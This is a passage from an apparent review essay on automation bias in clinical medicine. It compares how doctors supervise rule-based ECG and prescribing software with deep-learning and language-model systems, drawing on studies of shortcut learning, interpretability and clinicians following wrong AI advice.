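None of these results comes from deep learning, which had not reached commercial ECG machines when residents took part in the studies by Tsai and by Southern and Arnsten. The Swedish centres used a program from the University of Glasgow. It relied mainly on written rules, as Macfarlane, Devine and Clark explained in 2005 in *The University of Glasgow (Uni-G) ECG Analysis Program*. They had tried neural networks for detecting atrial fibrillation but found that conventional methods did equally well. They kept small networks only to help recognise one kind of abnormal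 wave, which is not used to diagnose atrial fibrillation.

### When staff ignore the computer

Supervision can also fail in the opposite way, when people ignore correct warnings. Hospital prescribing software often produces so many irrelevant alerts that staff override most alerts, including some that matter, a problem known as alert fatigue. If 95 out of every 100 alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses all 100 unread is right 95 times and saves a lot of effort, but five patients get a prescription that the software had correctly questioned. Lyell's students saw only a few alerts, and every correct one concerned a serious danger, so they rarely overrode the correct ones.

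People with alert fatigue can still rely too much on the same software. A doctor may dismiss every alert and still assume that a prescription without one is safe. Too many false alarms lead doctors to dismiss alerts, but their trust in a prescription without an alert depends on how seldom the program seems to miss a problem.

Most of the clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* said they did not trust current ECG software. One said that ignoring the computer's reading was "probably the first thing you get taught". Another recalled being unsettled when the machine reported a severe type of heart attack that the clinician could not find on the recording.

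Such statements are weak evidence about how people behave when the computer is wrong. Skitka's students underrated their aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions. The clinician in the false heart attack case had been told for years to disregard the machine, but still felt inclined to believe it. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the interviewees were not the Swedish doctors, but supervisors who say they are sceptical may still miss errors.

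### Could the supervisors have looked inside?

These systems were easier to inspect than a neural network, but often harder to inspect than MYCIN. The Glasgow program prints the reasons for a diagnosis only if the user chooses a report style that includes them. Lindow and colleagues knew of no publication that described in detail how such programs detect atrial fibrillation. According to *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset* (Strodthoff, Mehari and colleagues, 2023), the part of the Glasgow program that measures the waves is closed source, as is its counterpart in a rival program, 12SL. The decision rules of 12SL appear in a manual for physicians, but a busy doctor is unlikely to consult it.

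The ECG studies are therefore only moderate evidence that people over-rely on systems whose workings they can inspect. They are better evidence that people accept wrong advice even when they can check the answer themselves, since a doctor with enough skill can read the recording without knowing anything about the program.

Lyell's experiment shows more clearly that opacity cannot be the sole cause of over-reliance. The students knew what each alert claimed, could check it in the handbook at once and had been told to do so, yet they obeyed 64.3% of the false alerts. Opacity could still make over-reliance worse, but none of these studies measured by how much, because none compared supervisors who were given a system's reasons with supervisors who were not. A radiologist who doubts a neural network's score has no reference like the handbook, which let students find out that an alert was false.

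## What changes for the supervisor when a system has learned from data?

Lyell's students could check an alert because somebody had written down which medicines clash. A deep-learning system gets its criteria from training, which adjusts the weights until the average error on past cases is as small as possible. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

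Here n is the number of past cases, xᵢ is one of them (such as an X-ray), yᵢ is its recorded answer, and f is the network's output with weights θ. L measures the error between the output and the recorded answer.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) uses cross-entropy, a common choice of L. If the record is labeled pneumonia and the network gives pneumonia a probability p, the error is −ln p. The error is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors.

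The training formula measures average error and contains nothing about lungs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. Two sets of weights with the same average error score equally well, even if one responds to cloudy patches in the lung and the other to something irrelevant. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call this underspecification and trace shortcuts and several other faults to it.

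### No rule to hold the output against

The supervisor of an expert system can check separately whether the program followed its rules and whether the rules are good. For example, an ECG program may be written to report first-degree heart block when an interval exceeds 200 milliseconds. If it reports heart block and a doctor measures the interval at 180, the doctor has found an error, regardless of whether 200 is the right threshold. A cardiologist can also dispute the threshold itself.

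A network that detects pneumonia has no explicit rule that the supervisor can check its diagnosis against. Checking the arithmetic would rarely help, because the computer almost always does it correctly, even when the diagnosis is absurd. The supervisor can only check the diagnosis itself, which means making it again.

Bainbridge's "impossible task" assumed decisions that people can fully specify, but developers mostly use deep learning for decisions that nobody can specify that way. Radiologists, for example, can recognise a tumour without being able to write down how they do it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that rule-based programs struggled with the breadth of information that goes into a diagnosis. For many images, then, the realistic alternative to a network is no program at all, so using a network does not deprive the supervisor of rules they would otherwise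 have had.

### Seven million weights

The network that Zech and colleagues used had 6,963,081 weights and similar adjustable numbers. Reading them nonstop at one per second would take about 80 days. Doing so would not help the supervisor, because a network can spread one concept over many units, and a single unit can respond to several unrelated things.

INTERNIST-1 stored the importance of fever as a rating, but no single weight in an X-ray network stores the importance of fever or of anything else with a medical name. The user sees only the input image and the output number, and cannot trace the steps between them as a user of MYCIN could. Some products add a heat map of the image regions that influenced the number. Zech and colleagues called such methods inexact, and whether they help users is a separate question.

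### The hospital in the X-ray

Zech and colleagues tested whether networks that detect pneumonia at one hospital also work at another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

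A network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Part of the explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray would have an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where ranking by hospital cannot help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

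Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

That result shows that the images contain the information, but a network doesn't necessarily rely on everything it could detect. An experiment by Zech and colleagues provides better evidence. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same in every group while varying how unevenly the cases were split between the two hospitals.

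| Pneumonia rate in the training data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it had learned from, but it did not improve on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. Networks that learned from a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital, so a change of hospital does not always reduce performance. But the pattern in the first column of results is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut for detecting pneumonia.

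If an expert system had a rule that added risk for every Mount Sinai patient, the rule would be written down and a doctor could object to it. A radiologist at Mount Sinai watching the network would see only its scores, which were often right. Even the researchers missed some clues at first. A network could tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without a mistake, and people noticed that the emergency scanners stored their images with inverted colours only after looking through them.

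Testing at other hospitals does not expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so a network can learn to detect the tube. Since doctors elsewhere use tubes too, the network might do well in many hospitals and still miss newly arrived patients who have no tube yet.

### Failure without a sign

A shortcut causes trouble under distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from those in training. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but an ordinary image classifier has no list of rules that could fail to cover a case. It returns a score for any picture of the right size, so a pneumonia network will give a photograph of a dog a probability of pneumonia.

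In practice, the data a system receives can differ from its training data in ways that are hard to notice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes an eye-disease system that worked on scans from one machine but not from another until its developers added a step to make the scans comparable. In another case, as acute kidney injury became less common over the years, a model that predicted it gave more false alarms. A doctor could not have told these alarms from those of earlier years.

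Expert systems can fail silently too. The rule about specks of calcium gives no warning about a lump, but anyone who reads it can see in advance that it doesn't cover lumps. People have to find a network's gaps by testing, and they can only test for differences they have thought of. Developers can add a check that refuses unfamiliar inputs, but it only works on inputs it recognises as unfamiliar.

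Chatbots pose a variant of this problem. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology cases that each paired a lung nodule with a dangerous second finding, such as air in the chest compressing the heart and lungs. When Shin asked four language models for all significant findings, they reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

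These were artificial cases, and neither model was among the strongest available in 2026. Still, the supervisor of an expert system can get a list of what the system can report. A doctor who has seen a chatbot mention such findings before may reasonably but wrongly assume that there are none when it doesn't mention any.

### When experience goes out of date

Supervisors who cannot see how a system works can still learn from experience how it behaves, as people do with most machines they do not understand. A radiologist might learn over several years that the software tends to mistake folds of skin for tumours, and discount its scores accordingly.

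Retraining can undo what a supervisor has learned about a system. If a programmer changes the heart block threshold in a rule-based system from 200 to 210 milliseconds, the supplier can announce the change, and it affects only recordings between those values. Retraining a network can change all its weights at once. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, some algorithms do not produce identical decisions when developers train them twice under identical conditions.

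Suppose two versions of a program are each wrong on 50 of the same 1,000 cases. They may share all 50 mistakes or none. If they share none, a supervisor who had learned to recognise the old mistakes has to learn to recognise the new ones, even though the advertised accuracy is unchanged.

This argument is based on how training works, not on observations of supervisors, so it does not show how much an update harms them in practice. Two versions trained on mostly the same images probably make many of the same mistakes. Most medical classifiers also stay fixed between releases, so a supplier could run the old and new versions on the same cases and publish those where their outputs differ.

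Sometimes nobody can retrain the system soon enough. If a regulator withdraws a drug, a programmer can delete it from a rule-based system the same day, but a learned system needs examples of the new practice, which don't exist yet. Until enough have accumulated, the supervisor has to remember which part of the advice is obsolete.

### Past decisions as the standard of truth

The recorded answers in the training formula are often human judgements. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that identifies plasma cells, whose share of the bone marrow helps doctors diagnose a blood cancer. Experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells. If developers settle each disagreement by majority vote, the training data record a definite answer but not the doubt about the cell. A reported accuracy of 94% then means that the software agrees with the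 recorded answer 94% of the time.

Expert systems also contain their authors' opinions, but the authors knew they were stating them. A system trained on data can pick up consequences of past decisions that nobody meant to teach it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the standard example, from a mid-1990s project.

The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules from patient records, including a rule that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. This pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A program that used the rule to decide who could stay at home would have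 withheld the care that had lowered their risk.

Neural networks were the most accurate method in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team judged them too risky for patients. It assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and the team knew several ways to repair that. However, the team worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that no readable rule had revealed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too but let them correct it by changing one weight.

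Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, and used a newer readable method. For each fact about a patient, it produces a graph that anyone can read, which shows how many points the fact adds to or subtracts from a risk score s. The probability of death is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An average patient has a score of about −2.2, or a 10% risk. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, which raises that risk to at least about 23%.

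The new model also took points off for asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the last two deductions have a similar cause to the first. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk, adds that the 1990s network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, and that nobody had noticed because the old rules did not cover chest pain.

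The researchers reasonably inferred the asthma pattern from the data rather than finding it inside the network. They could also have tested for it by changing "asthma" from no to yes in a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk fell. The dataset had 46 facts per patient, so testing each one would take an afternoon, and testing every pair would mean 1,035 combinations. An X-ray has no comparable value to change. The images in Zech's study measured 224 by 224 points, and none of those 50,176 points means anything by itself.

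### How much did hand-written rules really offer?

The asthma rule was readable even though a computer had learned it from data. So some of what supervisors lose with deep learning comes from the kind of model, not from learning itself. The newer readable model matched or nearly matched the neural network's accuracy on the pneumonia data. Where the inputs are named facts, as they often are in courts and welfare offices, a supervisor may be able to have a model that is both accurate and readable.

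Size limits this option, as it did for INTERNIST-1, whose numbers were easy to read one by one but whose combined effect was hard to predict. Caruana and colleagues also built a readable model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. It had over 4,000 terms, so they showed the six most important terms for each of three patients rather than trying to examine the model as a whole.

A supervisor may also be able to read a pattern without understanding it. Doctors can judge the asthma pattern because they know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. But the same model also shows small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues could only guess at the causes, such as the effects of retirement, so a supervisor would not know whether to correct the jumps.

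Learned systems have an advantage in testing because training them requires cases with known answers, and developers can set some of these aside for the test. Zech and colleagues kept the images of a fifth of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients out of training, then measured the network's errors on them. A supervisor needs an error rate measured this way to work out how much checking is worthwhile. Developers can test an expert system in the same way, but they can also finish one without collecting such cases.

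An error rate is only as reliable as the test cases used to measure it. The 0.931 in Zech's study came from patients the network had never seen, yet it still overstated how well the network would do in Indiana. Caruana (2022) points out in a set of slides that a model earns a high test score for predicting that asthma lowers risk, because the test patients received the same intensive care as the training patients. An average can also hide errors on the cases that matter. Plasma cells may make up between 1% and 15% of the cells in a sample, so software that never found one would still be right about 85% to 99% of the cells. Even an accurate error rate does not show the supervisor which outputs are wrong.

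### What can people now see inside a network?

Researchers have become better at finding structure in networks that people can interpret. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal numbers for each image as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the images in which it is most active.

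*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied this tool to a model of chest X-rays and got features that were easier to interpret than the model's own units. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) replaced a medical imaging model's internal description of each image with just ten features and kept up to 87.8% of its performance on later tasks. Ten features are few enough for a doctor to read, but some performance was lost even in the best case, so they leave out part of what the full model uses.

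Fel and colleagues then repaired a chest X-ray classifier. They used a sparse autoencoder to find misleading concepts in the classifier automatically, then penalised it during training for relying on them. In a test where the misleading concept was correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, the repaired classifier did about as well as possible even on the patient group on which it performed worst. The 1990s team had no comparable way to search a network for patterns that the team had not thought of.

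Barez and colleagues list several problems with these tools, including that a sparse autoencoder can yield different features when retrained from another random start. They also consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the most serious failures. Fel and colleagues found that after a repair, their original detector could stop detecting a concept that was still present in the network, although a newly fitted detector usually found it.

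For now, this work mainly helps developers and auditors, who can spend weeks on one model. They could have used it to remove the hospital shortcut before a radiologist saw a score. The radiologist still gets a score, perhaps with some named features beside it, and has a minute to decide.

### Are people any easier to read?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli and the same three colleagues argue that critics of this opacity hold software to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. A radiologist who calls a woman back can say that a lump had an irregular edge, but cannot describe the brain activity behind that judgement. The radiologist may even have thought of that reason only afterwards.

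People nevertheless accept such reasons from one another. Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance" for explaining behaviour by beliefs and aims instead of inner machinery. They conclude that software should give similar explanations, and that these are preferable to accounts of its inner structure.

This argument is persuasive about what an institution owes someone who is refused a loan or parole. That person needs a reason they can accept or dispute, and a printout of weights would not give them one. A supervisor, however, has to identify wrong outputs, and a plausible reason that has little to do with how the system reached its output could make a wrong one more convincing.

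In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that software can be as transparent as people, but objects that the two are opaque in different ways. Human thinking is hidden, but it varies little between people and changes slowly, whereas AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and change fast. Hill's main worries are new forms of discrimination and catastrophic decisions by very powerful AI, but the point applies equally to a supervisor trying to guess where a system will go wrong.

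Hill may overstate how uniform people are, since specialists cannot agree on what counts as a plasma cell. Even so, a radiologist who checks a colleague's work knows from experience which tumours are easy to overlook, but would have little reason to suspect that a network had given a woman a low score because of the scanner that took the image.

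## Do professionals follow deep-learning advice when it is wrong?

A radiologist who doubts a network's score has to read the image again and trust that reading over the score. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how well radiologists do this. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast looks, which guides follow-up. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

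Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists would score about 62% across the 40 mammograms, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The very experienced radiologists therefore improved on the machine's performance about as little as the students in Skitka's first experiment did, and the other two groups scored lower than the machine.

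The drop from 80% to 20% overstates the harm done by bad advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, and some of the gap exists because the good suggestions helped. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient depended on the ratings.

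An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes provides the missing baseline, because its readers also worked without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers also made fewer and shorter eye fixations in these cases. Readers could miss a woman's tumour in the same way if the AI gives her a low score. The result also fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that people pay less attention to the evidence when they trust a machine. But the group was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen cases with many AI errors.

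### How much does experience protect?

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar test with brain scans. Nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries), once with AI marks and once without. Some marks were false alarms, and the last two rows of the table show how often readers reported no aneurysm on the scans with false marks.

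| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI mark | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The false marks did not change how often the most experienced readers called a brain scan unremarkable, but wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced readers of mammograms. One possible reason is that an expert can inspect the particular artery that is marked, while a suggested rating is an overall judgement with nothing as specific to check. However, each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings, which is too few to rule out a modest effect.

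Trainees showed the same pattern in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Radiology residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of cases when the AI's cancer risk estimate was right and in 67.3% when researchers had deliberately made it wrong. The estimates affected early-stage residents' diagnostic accuracy much more than advanced residents' accuracy.

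### A working network and its own mistakes

Dratsch's experiment used planted mistakes, whereas the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* used the actual mistakes of a working deep-learning program. The program detected tumour cells and calculated their percentage of all the cells in an image. The researchers trained it on one collection of breast cancer images, then applied it to images from that collection and two others, one of which showed bowel cancer. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers attribute these errors to distribution shift.

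The 28 participants worked in pathology, most as pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with the program's answer displayed. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that a common genetic test requires.

In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched to the program's side of the 25% line. They went from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38 (a negative consultation rate of about 7%). Yet their estimates came closer to the truth on average. When they had no time limit, the mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points without the program to 11.7 with it.

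Most participants did not simply copy the program. The study measures reliance with a ratio:

$$r = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

I is the person's independent estimate, A is the program's figure and F is the person's final estimate. The ratio r is 0 if the person ignores the program and 1 if the person adopts its figure. The average was 0.51, about halfway. Suppose the true figure is 20%, a pathologist estimates 20% and the program shows 40%. If the pathologist cautiously compromises on 30%, r is 0.5 and the estimate crosses the 25% line, which turns a right answer into a wrong one.

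Half of the estimates had a ten-second limit. Reliance rose from 0.48 without the limit to 0.54 with it. Each condition had 19 negative consultations, but the average error in them was 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this difference is only suggestive.

As in Friedman's study, no group repeated the task without the program, so some of the 38 negative consultations may have had nothing to do with the program. Someone who says 23% one day might well say 27% two weeks later, even without using it.

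### Fluent advice from language models

A language model can give a wrong diagnosis with confident prose supporting it, whereas a rating is only a category or number. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of how doctors respond to such advice, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases.

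Doctors given unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered suggestions averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors did not have to consult the suggestions, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The 14-point difference is an average that includes three cases without planted errors. If the planted errors did not affect scores in those cases, they lowered scores in the other three by an average of about 28 points.

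Like Dratsch's study, the trial compares good advice with bad advice. Sánchez also points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not prevent the errors, but it cannot show whether training reduced them.

For *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine doctors through a paid online panel. They showed each participant 21 short cases, each with a recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and then immediately learned whether it had been correct, so they had good reason to become suspicious. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, but they accepted more than 80% of the correct ones, so they could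 partly tell the two apart.

Participants also rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about three-quarters of a point lower than in the correct ones, on a seven-point scale. Many apparently doubted the wrong advice but accepted it anyway. Their answers affected only their points in the exercise, and the researchers did not verify that participants were nurses or doctors.

### How often would they have made the same mistake alone?

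A doctor whose diagnosis matches a wrong suggestion may have reached it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose illnesses the researchers had chosen because they were hard to diagnose. An assistant built on language models listened to all 260 consultations and produced possible diagnoses. The doctors saw these diagnoses in 140 consultations but not in the other 120, which made it possible to check how often they reached the same wrong diagnosis without seeing it.

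The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations in which doctors could see it, and the doctor's own first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these (57%). When the suggestion was hidden, it was wrong in 47 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 19 (40%). Doctors would therefore probably have made most of the 29 matching diagnoses without seeing the suggestion, because difficult cases misled them and the assistant in the same way.

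After adjustment, doctors who saw the wrong suggestion were 17 percentage points more likely to give it as their diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points less likely to 37 points more likely, so the study is compatible with no effect and with a large one. The assistant was useful overall, with the correct diagnosis among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, after adjustment. The company that makes the assistant is among the authors' affiliations. The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, which probably made it seem more helpful than it would be in a real clinic.

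This was the only one of the language-model experiments in which the system itself made the mistakes. Researchers usually plant errors that are clearly wrong, so doctors are less likely to have made those errors anyway. Experiments with planted errors can therefore show more clearly that people follow bad advice, but they may give a wrong estimate of how much harm a real system would add.

### Which mistakes get through, and past whom?

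Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment, with 2,784 online workers instead of professionals. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact written the figures by hand, modelling the errors on ones that language models had made. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and the figures given for four of them were wrong.

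Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions, although those definitions were on every screen. This difference is far larger than any effect of the experimental conditions. Whether supervisors catch a mistake seems to depend heavily on what it takes to check it, which is a problem for anyone supervising a network.

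Some workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no clear difference, and it did not matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Three examples may be too few to build or destroy trust. By comparison, Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before a wrong one could appear.

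A week earlier, a survey had asked 1,230 of the workers about their attitudes to AI. The more sceptical workers did better, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. More than half of the AI's figures were wrong, which favoured sceptics. With a system that is right 99 times out of 100, the same scepticism could easily do more harm than good.

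### People who reject good advice

Psychologists call the opposite tendency algorithm aversion. People distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found it, and that it is strongest in highly trained experts, including doctors. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still outperforms humans overall.

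This may partly explain a disappointing result reported by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use the language model GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. According to Sánchez, doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while the model scored 92% by itself. If the doctors had simply followed the model's advice, access to it should have raised their scores substantially. They may have dismissed good suggestions, or they may have asked the model poor questions and never received its best answer, but the trial did not test which.

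Doctors do not necessarily adopt a chatbot's assessments in everyday work either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some doctors had access to a chatbot's assessment. The researchers trained a classifier to tell these doctors' clinical notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. They consider this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's text. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, which concerns cases where the chatbot was wrong. If those cases were rare, doctors could have accepted every mistake without noticeably changing the notes as a whole.

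Radiology residents also changed few of their ratings in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026). Ten residents rated mammograms alone and, four weeks later, rated them again with their first ratings and a commercial program's output available. They changed 9.7% of 2,230 ratings, and their agreement with two experts improved modestly. The low rate of change does not prove that the residents judged independently of the program, because a resident who already agreed with it had nothing to change.

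The largest trial of AI-supported reading, MASAI, also had a good overall result. Sánchez reports that in this Swedish trial of Transpara, radiologists using the program detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading by two radiologists. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Automation bias evidently did not cancel out the program's benefits. Low scores from the program may still have led radiologists to miss some cancers, which the overall detection rate would not show.

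Algorithm aversion and automation bias can occur in the same group of people. Choudhury's participants rejected 16.5% of the correct recommendations and accepted half of the wrong ones. With more trust, they would have rejected fewer correct recommendations but accepted more wrong ones, so they needed a better way to tell good advice from bad.

### Are people more obedient than they were to expert systems?

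The 7% negative consultation rate in the pathology study looks similar to older results. In Friedman's study, doctors and students dropped a correct diagnosis in 6.0% of cases after using a hand-built diagnostic program. The pathology researchers describe their figure as consistent with the 6% to 11% range found in the earlier review by Goddard and colleagues.

But such rates combine a property of the machine with a property of the person. Let w be the share of all cases in which the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, and let s be the share of those cases in which the person gives in. The negative consultation rate is then

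$$N = w \times s$$

If the advice is wrong in 50% of cases (w) and people follow wrong advice 14% of the time (s), they follow wrong advice in 7% of all cases. The rate is also 7% if w is 7% and they follow wrong advice every time. Friedman's counts do not show how often the program's advice was wrong, so nobody can calculate s from them and compare it with the pathologists'.

Having people judge a case before they see the advice may also make them look more independent than they are at work. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement. Friedman's participants and the pathologists all judged first, but many real programs show their output as soon as the doctor opens the case.

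Studies that compare wrong advice with no advice avoid these problems, but their results vary widely within each generation of systems. With the older systems, a wrong computer reading of an ECG lowered residents' accuracy by nine percentage points in Tsai's trial. A false prescribing alert in Lyell's experiment raised by 57 points the share of students who left out a safe medicine. In the newer studies, the change was 17 points for the Spanish doctors, 32 for the breast-screening readers and 40 for inexperienced readers of brain scans. The most experienced brain-scan readers showed no change.

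These ranges overlap almost completely, so they give no sign that people follow AI more than they followed expert systems. They also do not show that people follow both equally, because the participants ranged from students to senior specialists and the tasks from looking up a medicine to reading an X-ray. That variation would make any difference between written rules and learned weights hard to see.

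### Does the advice have to come from a network?

Many of the newer experiments did not use deep-learning output. Dratsch's suggestions came from a purported AI, Beck's came from the researchers, and Qazi and colleagues altered a real model's answers. These experiments measure how people respond to advice labelled as AI, which matters because a doctor's trust depends on what the doctor believes about the system. But the radiologists in Dratsch's study might have followed the same suggestions just as often if Dratsch had attributed them to written rules or to a colleague.

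Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received identical incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. This suggests that the tendency to accept wrong advice is general, and that attributing the advice to AI adds little to it.

The same design could compare the two kinds of software. ECGs would suit it because doctors have used both rule-based and deep-learning programs to read them and can check the recordings themselves. Researchers would collect several hundred ECGs with known diagnoses and write one computer reading for each, some of them wrong. They would tell a random third of the doctors that the program applies criteria written by cardiologists, and another third that it is a neural network trained on a million past recordings. The rest would see no computer reading, to show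 how often doctors make the same mistakes unaided. The first two groups would see the same ECGs with the same readings, so any difference between them would have to come from what the doctors believed about the program.

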